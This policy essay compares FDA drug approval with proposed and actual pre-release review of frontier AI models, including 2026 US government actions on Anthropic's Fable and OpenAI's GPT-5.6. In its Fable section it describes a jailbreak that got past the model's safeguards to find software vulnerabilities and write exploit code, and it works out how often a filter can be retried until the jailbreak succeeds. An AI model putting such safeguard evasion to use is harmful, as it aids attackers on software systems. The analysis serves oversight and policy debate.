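The rule of three shows why expanding use in stages helps. If *n* conversations pass without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. A next stage of 10*n* conversations should produce at most about 30 failures, however large *n* is. Expanding from 100,000 conversations to a billion in one step risks about 30,000 failures, while doing it in four tenfold steps, and stopping when something goes wrong, risks about 30 at each step.

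This works only if the developer notices the failures, which is much harder than noticing that a trial patient has collapsed. Early users must also resemble later ones. Developers tend to give early access to trusted partners, which is sensible for limiting damage, but these partners are a poor sample of future attackers. Some failures are also too grave to allow even once, let alone 30 times.

Each phase of a drug trial usually enrolls more people than the last and is designed to answer a different question, and the late phases have control groups. A staged release of an AI model usually has no control group. A developer could easily create one by giving the new model to a random half of its customers and keeping the rest on the old one. That would be a real trial for harms to users, but it would reveal much less about harms to other people, because the victim of a fraud, for example, doesn't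 know which model the fraudster used.

### Harms on nobody's list

Drug trials can reveal harms they were not designed to find. The trial that ended the sale of Vioxx was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. It revealed the heart attacks because researchers followed and compared patients who took the drug and patients who did not. *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment* (Levin and Soukup, 2024), by two FDA statisticians, treats adverse events of special interest, the harms listed in advance for close attention, as only one of three parts of a safety assessment. A trial can detect harms outside that list because a drug's harms nearly always show up in the patient, who keeps coming back for check-ups.

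An AI model's harms may show up anywhere. A tester who reads a conversation sees the model's answer, but not what somebody does with it a month later. The problem Carpenter and Ezell raised, of harms that nobody can list or put odds on, is therefore worse for AI than in medicine. They also warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

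*Certified Safe* proposes a list of safety requirements for AI, modeled on aircraft certification. American aviation rules, for example, require that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse, because someone foresaw that danger and wrote a requirement for it. *Certified Safe* concedes that writing such a list may be the hardest part of approving AI, because evaluators will miss dangers and because a model can meet every requirement and still be unsafe if two small weaknesses combine.

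There is also a simpler difficulty with long lists. Some researchers propose to assign a probability to each claim about a model's safety and then combine them. *Certified Safe* gives an invented example of a claim that evaluators think is 99.7% likely to be true. That sounds high, but if a case for safety needed a hundred such claims, all independent, the chance that every one was true would be

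0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

and that leaves out the dangers nobody wrote down.

An imagined catastrophe should not be enough to ban an AI system. Carpenter and Ezell point out that anyone can invent a story in which the world ends, and that a regulator that banned whatever appeared in such a story would ban everything. They want worst-case exercises to include how people would probably respond. This is sensible, but it requires guessing how people would respond as well as what could go wrong.

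### What "effectiveness" could mean

The FDA accepts more risk, and more uncertainty about risk, when a drug offers more benefit. It may approve a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment after trials in relatively few people, but it wouldn't approve a headache pill on that evidence. Effectiveness is therefore part of the safety decision, and the FDA judges both for a specific use. It mostly assesses safety and efficacy in narrow contexts, which the Ada Lovelace Institute lists among the limits of the comparison with AI.

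Regulators could add up a model's benefits over all its uses, and average scores on large sets of tasks already do something like this. But an average score can't show whether benefits to some people justify the harm to others. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, whereas a model that saves programmers an hour a day may also help someone else commit a robbery.

A regulator could instead ignore benefits and set a limit on risk. From 1938 to 1962, American drug law required evidence only of safety. The rules for commercial rocket launches still work this way. According to *Certified Safe*, expected casualties from a launch may not exceed 0.0001, whatever the rocket is carrying. But applying such a limit requires an absolute estimate of risk, and no one can yet calculate expected casualties for a chatbot.

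A trial can measure a model's danger against what people already have, as Hong and colleagues did by giving the control group the internet. But if the control group in the next trial also gets last year's models, each new model may add little danger by comparison, and a regulator could approve ten in a row while the total danger grew a great deal. Medical devices have the same problem when each new one needs only to resemble the last. To avoid it, a regulator would have to keep comparing new models with the internet alone, even after everyone has AI.

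The most practical option is probably to test whether the safeguards work. A developer that says its safeguards prevent people from getting help with biological weapons has made a claim with a purpose, a population and a possible endpoint. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with three groups, one using only the internet, one using the model as sold, and one using it without safeguards. The 2025 trial measured ability rather than protection, because its models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous biology. The new trial would support a claim about one hazard, and each further hazard would need its own trial. If the model without safeguards helped novices no more than the internet did, as may have been true in 2025, the researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguards had prevented anything.

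## Proposals to approve general-purpose models before release, and the objections

A regulator with a veto has to approve or reject a whole model, but a test of one safeguard supports a claim about only one hazard. Stein and Dunlop's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute sets out in detail how the regulator could decide, as does *Certified Safe*, whose process is modelled on aircraft certification.

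Others have proposed the same thing in general terms. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to found modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. Javorsky's earlier *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argued for an agency with full access to each frontier model and the power to audit its developer. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Following the FDA's example would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would not settle what they must submit or what would count as proof.

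### A gate that starts light

Stein and Dunlop would require approval just before a developer makes a model widely available to businesses and the public. The developer would submit the documents it had compiled, including its own test results, red-teaming reports and outside audits. It might add results from a "sandbox", a small trial release under the regulator's supervision. The regulator would decide whether to approve the model, and in uncertain cases it would consult a committee of independent experts and representatives of industry, consumers and the people the model could affect. If the developer couldn't prove that the model was safe and ready for the market, it couldn't release the model widely.

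Hardly any developer could meet that burden today, because nobody has agreed on the tests. Stein and Dunlop therefore propose starting with strong transparency requirements and light approval requirements. The regulator would accept exploratory evidence at first, then set thresholds for approval once international standards existed for measuring a model's abilities and risks. Until then, a developer might give access only to a limited group, such as vetted researchers.

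Approval would be a weak check at first. A regulator that has not yet set a standard for passing can refuse a model because the developer has withheld information, but it has little basis for refusing one whose developer has openly disclosed alarming results. If it refused anyway, the developer could fairly complain that nobody had told it the standard. Stein and Dunlop argue that regulators should start early because they learn by making decisions, as the FDA did.

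The proposals leave open whether every general-purpose model should need approval before release or only those likely to affect the most people. Some of the measures they suggest for sorting models are available before release, such as how general a model is and how the developer will distribute it. Others, such as the number of users and of applications built on the model, are available only afterward, so regulators could use them to require a second review but not to decide whether a model needs a first one.

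### Certification from the first plan onwards

*Certified Safe* describes a longer process under a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The process would cover models that developers plan to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some smaller models with unusual designs or abilities.

| Phase | What the developer supplies | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of compute it plans to use | Whether the project needs certification |
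| Before training | The design, data and timetable, predicted abilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start, and in which data centres |
| Training | Test results from saved versions, a plan for the final tests, and the finished model | Whether training may continue, and which requirements the model must meet |
| Compliance | Results of the agreed tests, with arguments for requirements that no single test covers | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and under what conditions |
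| After deployment | Repeated tests, incident reports and notice of changes | Whether the approval stands |

For most projects, a board would make these decisions. Its members would be independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and any consultants it wanted.

The most original part is the forecast: before training, the developer predicts the range in which the model will score at several points during the run. If the model scores above a range, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board could stop the run if, for example, the model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through. Developers would have a reason to forecast accurately, because guessing too high would mean paying for security they didn't need and guessing too low would risk a pause. The rule also gives the regulator a reason to intervene before anyone has shown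 that the model is dangerous, much as the FDA can halt a trial for lack of information.

During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer would plan a test for each. Aircraft certification works this way, with standard rules for every aircraft and special conditions for new features, of which the Airbus A380 had 32. For an AI model, the list would also depend on where the developer meant to deploy it. A model for trusted employees might need fewer tests for bias than a public chatbot, but it would still need approval, so a developer couldn't legally avoid review by keeping its best model for internal use.

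The developer then runs the tests. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the tests and may add some of its own. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to deploy it more narrowly. Approval comes with a "deployment card" that lists the permitted conditions, and any other deployment is illegal. For a general-purpose model, the card partly substitutes for the intended use on a drug's label. It can limit who gets the model and with what safeguards, but it specifies little about what they will do with it.

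To pass, a model must meet every requirement with high confidence and also satisfy the board as a whole. *Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to the scheme as shallow, deep or too uncertain to call. Two of the deep obstacles are writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them, which together make up most of the decision. Another is preventing a developer from secretly using an unapproved model or substituting one for the model that passed. Inspectors might not notice the substitution, so the scheme relies partly on protecting employees who report it. Regulators learned of Volkswagen's cheating software when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them.

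*Certified Safe* defends its choice of template with aviation's safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft certified by the Federal Aviation Administration crashed. Boeing had persuaded the agency to exempt the aircraft from one requirement and had hidden what it knew about unsafe systems. It later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A new certifier examining AI models would be at least as easy to mislead as an agency with decades of experience and physical aircraft to inspect.

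### Which layer to approve

Some people who want strict regulation think that these schemes approve the wrong thing. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA's methods transfer best to applications, where a reviewer can ask whether a product is safe and effective for a known task. With a base model, the reviewer would have to identify all the possible harms in advance, which may be impossible. The institute would still require developers to document their base models and training data, because application reviewers need that information. Its conclusions grew out of a meeting of specialists in the FDA, the drug industry and AI, who didn't always agree, according to an earlier institute memo.

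Critics with very different politics have reached a similar view. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that a specialised agency is useful if it concentrates expertise that a legislature lacks. But judging AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging AI in transport or music, and dozens of existing agencies already have that knowledge. In the paper's view, an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". R Street would have officials look at each application, ask whether markets and existing law deal with its risks, and fill only the remaining gaps.

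Stein and Dunlop reply that if regulators wait for applications, the risks may already have spread. A few developers supply models to a great many companies, so correcting a model at the source reaches all of them. They also propose a second approval for applications in critical fields, similar to the FDA's treatment of ready-made software inside medical devices. An energy company, for example, could use an approved model in its control system only if the energy regulator approved that use too. The second review would be easier because the first had already covered the model. Both camps therefore want approval for at least some high-risk applications, but they disagree about whether the model needs it as well.

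The reply is strongest for deliberate misuse, such as phishing, because criminals don't seek approval from sector regulators. No hospital or transport agency is responsible for testing whether a new model can break into computer networks, and few people can do such tests. R Street's point about expertise therefore supports a small specialised body for that job, although it counts against an agency for all of AI.

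AI Now's objection still limits what approval before release could establish. A regulator could refuse a model that failed a good test for one harm without having a complete list of harms, but it would need that list to call a model safe. Approving a general-purpose model would therefore show only that it had passed certain tests, and the name "FDA for AI" would encourage the public to believe more than that.

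### Supervising developers as if they were banks

For base models, the AI Now Institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution will cause others to fail. It doesn't develop the comparison, but the main features of bank supervision are well known.

Bank supervisors license a bank and then examine it for as long as it operates, rather than approving each loan. Banks must fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and the largest banks need more of it because so many others depend on them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve also estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and can restrict dividends if the losses would leave the bank too weak. The biggest banks must also plan for their own collapse, so that they can close without a public rescue.

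A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products is in a similar position to a large bank. Permanent examiners could follow its work as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, but with legal powers. They could make it rehearse withdrawing a model overnight, and require hospitals or power companies that rely on the model to keep a fallback. Supervision also works better than approval for a product that changes every week, because nobody has to decide when a modified model has become a new one. Altman's 2023 proposal to license developers was closer to supervision than to drug approval.

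The comparison with banks fails on capital, because money can cover a bank's losses but no reserve fund can undo an epidemic. Supervision also depends on officials acting on what they find. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix them. If a regulator with a veto does nothing, by contrast, the product stays off the market.

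A government could use both bank-style supervision and approval before release. Supervision suits the risk that many companies depend on one model, while approval suits the risk that somebody will misuse a new ability as soon as it is available. Banking law already combines the two, since a bank needs permission for the largest steps, such as opening or merging with another bank.

### Delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, by the same critics as the R Street article, appeared in 2026 after a White House adviser compared releasing AI models to approving drugs. Its main objection is that delays in approval cause deaths that nobody counts. It says the FDA approved propranolol, an early beta-blocker, three years after Europe did, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and chest pain until 1978. In 1988, more than a thousand people protested outside the agency's headquarters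 for access to experimental AIDS treatments. Early in the Covid pandemic, the FDA's procedures held up testing. The critics blame officials' incentives, and Javorsky, who wants an FDA for AI, agrees that regulators have little reason to take risks.

These cases are real, but the doubts that Carpenter and Ting raised about Wardell's figure also apply to the critics' estimate that the delay in approving beta-blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. American doctors may also prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA hasn't approved, so once propranolol was on sale, patients with high blood pressure could get it. The FDA later created faster routes for serious diseases, partly in response to the AIDS protests.

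Delay has also saved people. When Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month, received the application for thalidomide in 1960, the drug had been on sale in Germany for three years. Representatives of the American company visited her dozens of times, and colleagues called her unreasonable, but she was still holding out for better evidence when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe in 1961. The delay protected Americans because other countries had gone first and because the drug harmed only the families who took it. Neither advantage is assured with AI. If one country holds a model back and no other country releases it, regulators learn nothing about its dangers just by waiting. If another country releases it, criminals there can use it to attack people anywhere.

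The critics' objection about speed is stronger. They note that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Most of a drug's development time goes to laboratory work and trials, but the FDA's review alone takes six to ten months. A review that long would use up 40% to 100% of such a model's commercial life. R Street adds that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before it was finished.

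*Certified Safe* proposes to shorten the delay by having the regulator and developer agree on the tests while the model is still training, and having the regulator check results as they arrive. After approval, the developer could fix a safety problem without taking the model down if it notified the regulator, which might repeat some of the tests. These measures would help, but a serious review would still take weeks or months.

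Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on more than its length. Suppose that a new model is worth *b* a month more than the model it replaces, and that a review delays it by *d* months. Let *p* be the probability that the review prevents a disaster, and *H* the cost of that disaster. The review pays for itself if

p × H > b × d

If *b* is $5 billion a month and *d* is three months, the delay costs $15 billion. A review with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster is then worth having if the disaster would cost more than $1.5 trillion. At a 0.1% chance, the disaster would have to cost more than $15 trillion. The value of *b* is lower than it would be if the review stopped progress across the economy, because the previous model stays on sale. But *p* may also be very low, since it is the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the chance that the tests reveal the danger. People who agree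 on the other values can still disagree about *p* by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has the data to settle the disagreement.

An approval requirement could also let some people use a model before it is approved. The critics accept that people who defend computer networks should get powerful new models early. Stein and Dunlop's proposal for limited access before approval would allow that, much as some patients can get an experimental drug outside a trial.

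### Who can afford approval

A clinical trial with several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars. Stein and Dunlop say the results are fewer companies, weaker competition, higher prices and research directed towards profit. Javorsky points out that small companies often make the breakthroughs in medicine but depend on large ones to buy or finance them, and that most small AI companies already depend on large technology firms for computing power. R Street also sees the expense as a reason to distrust companies that ask to be regulated, because an established developer that helps to write the rules can make them expensive for its rivals.

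Javorsky also reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, or by half every nine or ten years. Regulation is probably one of the causes, but the period begins twelve years before companies had to prove that drugs worked, and it continues after Congress gave the FDA money to speed up reviews. Later companies also had to improve on the drugs that earlier ones had found.

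*Certified Safe* rates the burden on small firms as a shallow problem, because only very large training runs would need approval. The arithmetic supports this for now. Ten trials on the scale of the 2025 biology experiment would cost about $19 million. That is about 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, which *Certified Safe* expected by 2027, but 19 times the cost of a million-dollar run. The exemption for small runs therefore provides nearly all of the protection, and it will cover fewer small firms as computing gets cheaper.

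Regulators can help small applicants directly. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's counterpart to the FDA, has an office that advises small and medium-sized companies and reduces their fees. The share of such applicants that won approval rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020, which Stein and Dunlop attribute partly to the office. These figures leave out the companies the objection is about, those that never applied because they couldn't afford the trials.

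### Who pays the regulator, and who advises it

Stein and Dunlop put industry fees at about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget in 2023. The AI Now Institute cites a higher estimate, 65% in 2022, and the two may differ because they cover different parts of the agency's work. A company pays its application fee whether or not the drug succeeds, so the fee doesn't buy an approval. But the FDA negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, and reports to the companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The agency meets with companies far more often than with the public.

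Such deadlines may affect decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data.

An AI regulator would be more exposed than the FDA to pressure from the companies that fund it. The FDA collects fees from so many companies that it can displease any one of them with little risk to its budget. If five developers supplied half of an AI agency's budget in equal shares, each would fund a tenth of it. Stein and Dunlop nevertheless favour compulsory fees, partly because they protect a regulator from politicians who might cut its budget. The legislature could keep that benefit and remove much of the danger by setting the fee in law, for instance as a fixed percentage of revenue, so that developers could not negotiate it with the regulator.

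Expertise is harder to separate from the industry. Stein and Dunlop report that about a quarter of the FDA's outside advisers had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and that the agency regularly waived its ban on such conflicts because it needed the advisers. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioids while working for companies that sold them. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA until 2019, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to accommodate it, though none of this proves that any particular decision was corrupt.

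The EMA bars its experts from having financial interests in the companies they oversee, and publishes their CVs and declarations of interests. An AI regulator that copied this rule would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, because they work for or own shares in the developers. It would have to train its own experts and pay them well. For comparison, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator has about 700.

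### Politicians and courts

Even a regulator free of industry influence can come under pressure from its own government. In 2011 the FDA decided to let women and girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. A federal judge threw out the restriction in 2013 and called Sebelius's decision politically motivated.

The temptation to interfere would be greater with AI, because chatbots talk about politicians. A government that disliked a model's answers could delay its approval on safety grounds, or tell the developer what would speed it up. R Street warns of such political meddling, and of formal audits that give every opponent of AI another chance to block it. The usual protections are published standards, written reasons for decisions, a deadline and a right to appeal. These work better for numerical tests than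 for broad judgements about whether a model is ready for the market, so Stein and Dunlop's approval gate would be most open to abuse in its early years, while it is still flexible.

American courts would also limit the agency's flexibility. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In 2022 it ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. The AI Now Institute advises any legislature that creates an AI agency to grant such powers expressly. Stein and Dunlop want the regulator to update its requirements often through binding guidance. But guidance from an American agency generally doesn't bind anyone, and binding rules need a period of public comment. The special conditions in *Certified Safe* may avoid this problem if the statute lets the agency write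 them for each model.

### Does approving a model restrain speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before someone may publish. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech, such as chatbots, looks very much like a prior restraint. R Street states the underlying idea: "If 'code is speech,' then 'algorithms are speech' too." A court might also see developers' choices about which texts to train on and which requests to refuse as editorial decisions like a newspaper's.

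The free-speech objection has precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. But in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech, but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did.

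In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses, because the prosecution had punished his speech. The FDA kept its power to stop companies from selling unapproved drugs. The AI Now Institute concludes that pre-release approval for AI might work better if it controlled the sale of a product rather than its marketing.

The content of the test would matter as much as the legal trigger. Some requirements would restrict a model's capabilities, such as being able to break into a bank's computers. Others would restrict what it says, and a rule against spreading misinformation would need someone in government to decide what is true. *Certified Safe* would include both kinds, under catastrophic and societal harms. Courts are much more likely to strike down restrictions on what a model says, which are also the kind a hostile government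 would find most useful. A ban on instructions for making a pathogen falls somewhere between the two, because it restricts words to prevent what a reader could do with them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for pre-release approval. A company that sells access to a chatbot is running a service, and governments license many services. Posting a file of weights for anyone to download is closer to publishing, as Bernstein wanted to do with encryption code, so the constitutional objection to requiring approval is strongest here. The case for requiring it is also strongest here, because this is the one kind of release that nobody can take back.

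## Government review before release in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the American government began reviewing some of the most capable AI models before their general release, without a new law or a new agency. That summer it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The same ability can help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them.

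The Trump administration took office opposed to government oversight of AI models. It revoked Biden's order and renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by early May CAISI had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. It is small. In January, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, roughly what the FDA would have charged for three new drug applications in 2022.

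On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the administration was studying an executive order on models that could create security vulnerabilities. He said companies would release these models after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this would have required developers to prove their models safe and allowed the government to block their release, but the order that followed did neither.

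President Trump was due to sign a draft order on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The draft asked developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed privately on June 2 allowed up to 30 days. Little else of substance had changed, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

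### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and to set a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, designates it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

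A developer may ask whether a model in development will count under the order. If the model will count, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. The order does not specify how long they have the model before its public release, so the whole process could take longer than 30 days.

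Every step is voluntary for the developer, and one clause states that the order's provisions on frontier models don't authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement because it cites no statute that would allow one. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well in the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if a major developer declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the danger.

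### The withdrawal and return of Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

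Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to let any foreign national use either model, wherever that person was. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

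The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg saw a copy and reported, in an article carried by News Times (2026), that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

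The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

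The government could have made a better case than the one it is known to have made. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so a broad enough jailbreak would turn the public product into the restricted one, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find such a jailbreak eventually. The Amazon technique was narrow, though, and nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the government adopted a similar scale, it could serve part of the purpose that an agreed endpoint serves in a drug trial.

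On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and let a list of organisations use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

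Fable returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But at a 1% failure rate, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also interrupts more of ordinary users' harmless programming work.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

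Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a release. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies instead of the public. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman had told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which would mean OpenAI was asking permission, not just giving notice.

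OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the highest cyber risk level in its own safety framework. In tests on the code of two web browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete attack on its own. The company said this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, after 13 days. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The review may well have improved the model, but outsiders can't judge that without a list of the changes.

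When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This accurately describes the executive order. But when OpenAI got the request, the government had already ordered its main rival's best model off the market, so refusing would have been risky.

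The delay itself lasted only 13 days, or 3 to 4% of the commercial life of a model that stays current for 10 to 15 months. A review as long as the FDA's would take up far more of that time.

### The August framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was finished, and went through it with several companies the next day. It decided not to publish the document, although the order makes only the tests and the threshold secret. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the government didn't have to "broadcast" the document just because it was unclassified.

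Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings and talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

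The limit on employees' access is the most interesting of these terms because it addresses the danger from internal use, which a check only at release would miss. For up to a month, a participating developer can't use the new model freely within the company. But if the developer submits the model only when it is nearly finished, its staff may already have been using it for months.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which at least avoids the free-speech objection where it is strongest. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, whereas a developer could withdraw the models that the government does review, as Anthropic did with Fable.

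Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that smaller laboratories didn't know its terms. A small developer therefore can't tell whether its next model will be covered or how to become a trusted partner.

### Compared with FDA approval

The executive order provides for testing, but the power to stop a model came from the export controls.

| Feature | FDA approval of a new drug | Executive Order 14409 | Export controls on Fable and Mythos |
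|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute written for the purpose | A presidential order that cites no specific statute | Most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Public standard | Yes, in law, regulations and guidance | No: the tests and threshold are classified | None |
| Range of risks | All known harms in the labelled use, weighed against benefits | Cyber capabilities; the framework adds undefined national security risks | Use by foreign military intelligence |
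| Deadline | A target of ten months, or six for priority drugs | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | None; the controls applied "until further notice" |
| Written reasons | A letter listing what the company must fix | Not required | A letter without technical details |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then the courts | None; the order creates no enforceable rights | Very limited, because the statute exempts such decisions from the usual law on court review |
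| Power to refuse | Yes | No | Yes for foreign nationals, which in practice meant everyone |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, such as chip-making equipment for particular Chinese customers. Applying such a letter to every foreigner in the world was new. Because the letter in the Fable episode relied on export law, it restricted only foreigners, although American criminals could also have exploited the safeguards if they really were too weak. The letter protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

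Some of the secrecy is justified. A drug company gains nothing from knowing how its trial will measure blood sugar, because that knowledge doesn't change patients' blood sugar. But a developer that had the exact questions in a hacking test could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could use them as a list of what to attack. An agency can keep the questions secret and still publish the kind of ability it tests for, the level that triggers a review, and what it expects of a model that reaches that level.

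The lack of a published standard matters more than the lack of a formal veto. Firms in Henry and Ottaviani's model give up on research earlier when they can't rely on the regulator's standard. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards beforehand and still lost the model three days after launch. This gives developers a reason to invest less in passing the tests and more in staying on good terms with the White House.

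The order arguably handles the range of risks better than a full copy of the FDA would, because officials test for one kind of danger, in which a model's success is fairly easy to measure, and don't have to declare the whole model safe. However, the order provides no test for help with biological weapons, or for a model that escapes its developer's control.

### Criticism and defence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the government has built something that may be worse. The FDA must work within powers that Congress gave it, decide on technical grounds, publish reasons and hear appeals. Cato writes that nobody knew what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Companies had to negotiate in private, and the White House needed only some legal tool, such as export controls, to punish a company it disliked.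 Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and puts the regulator under oversight.

Most of this is persuasive, but Anthropic had cooperated with the tests, so the Fable case doesn't show, as Cato says it does, that companies which refuse them will probably face retaliation. There are other reasons to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused it unrestricted use of its models, and the two were in court. The informal process was also much faster than any the FDA runs.

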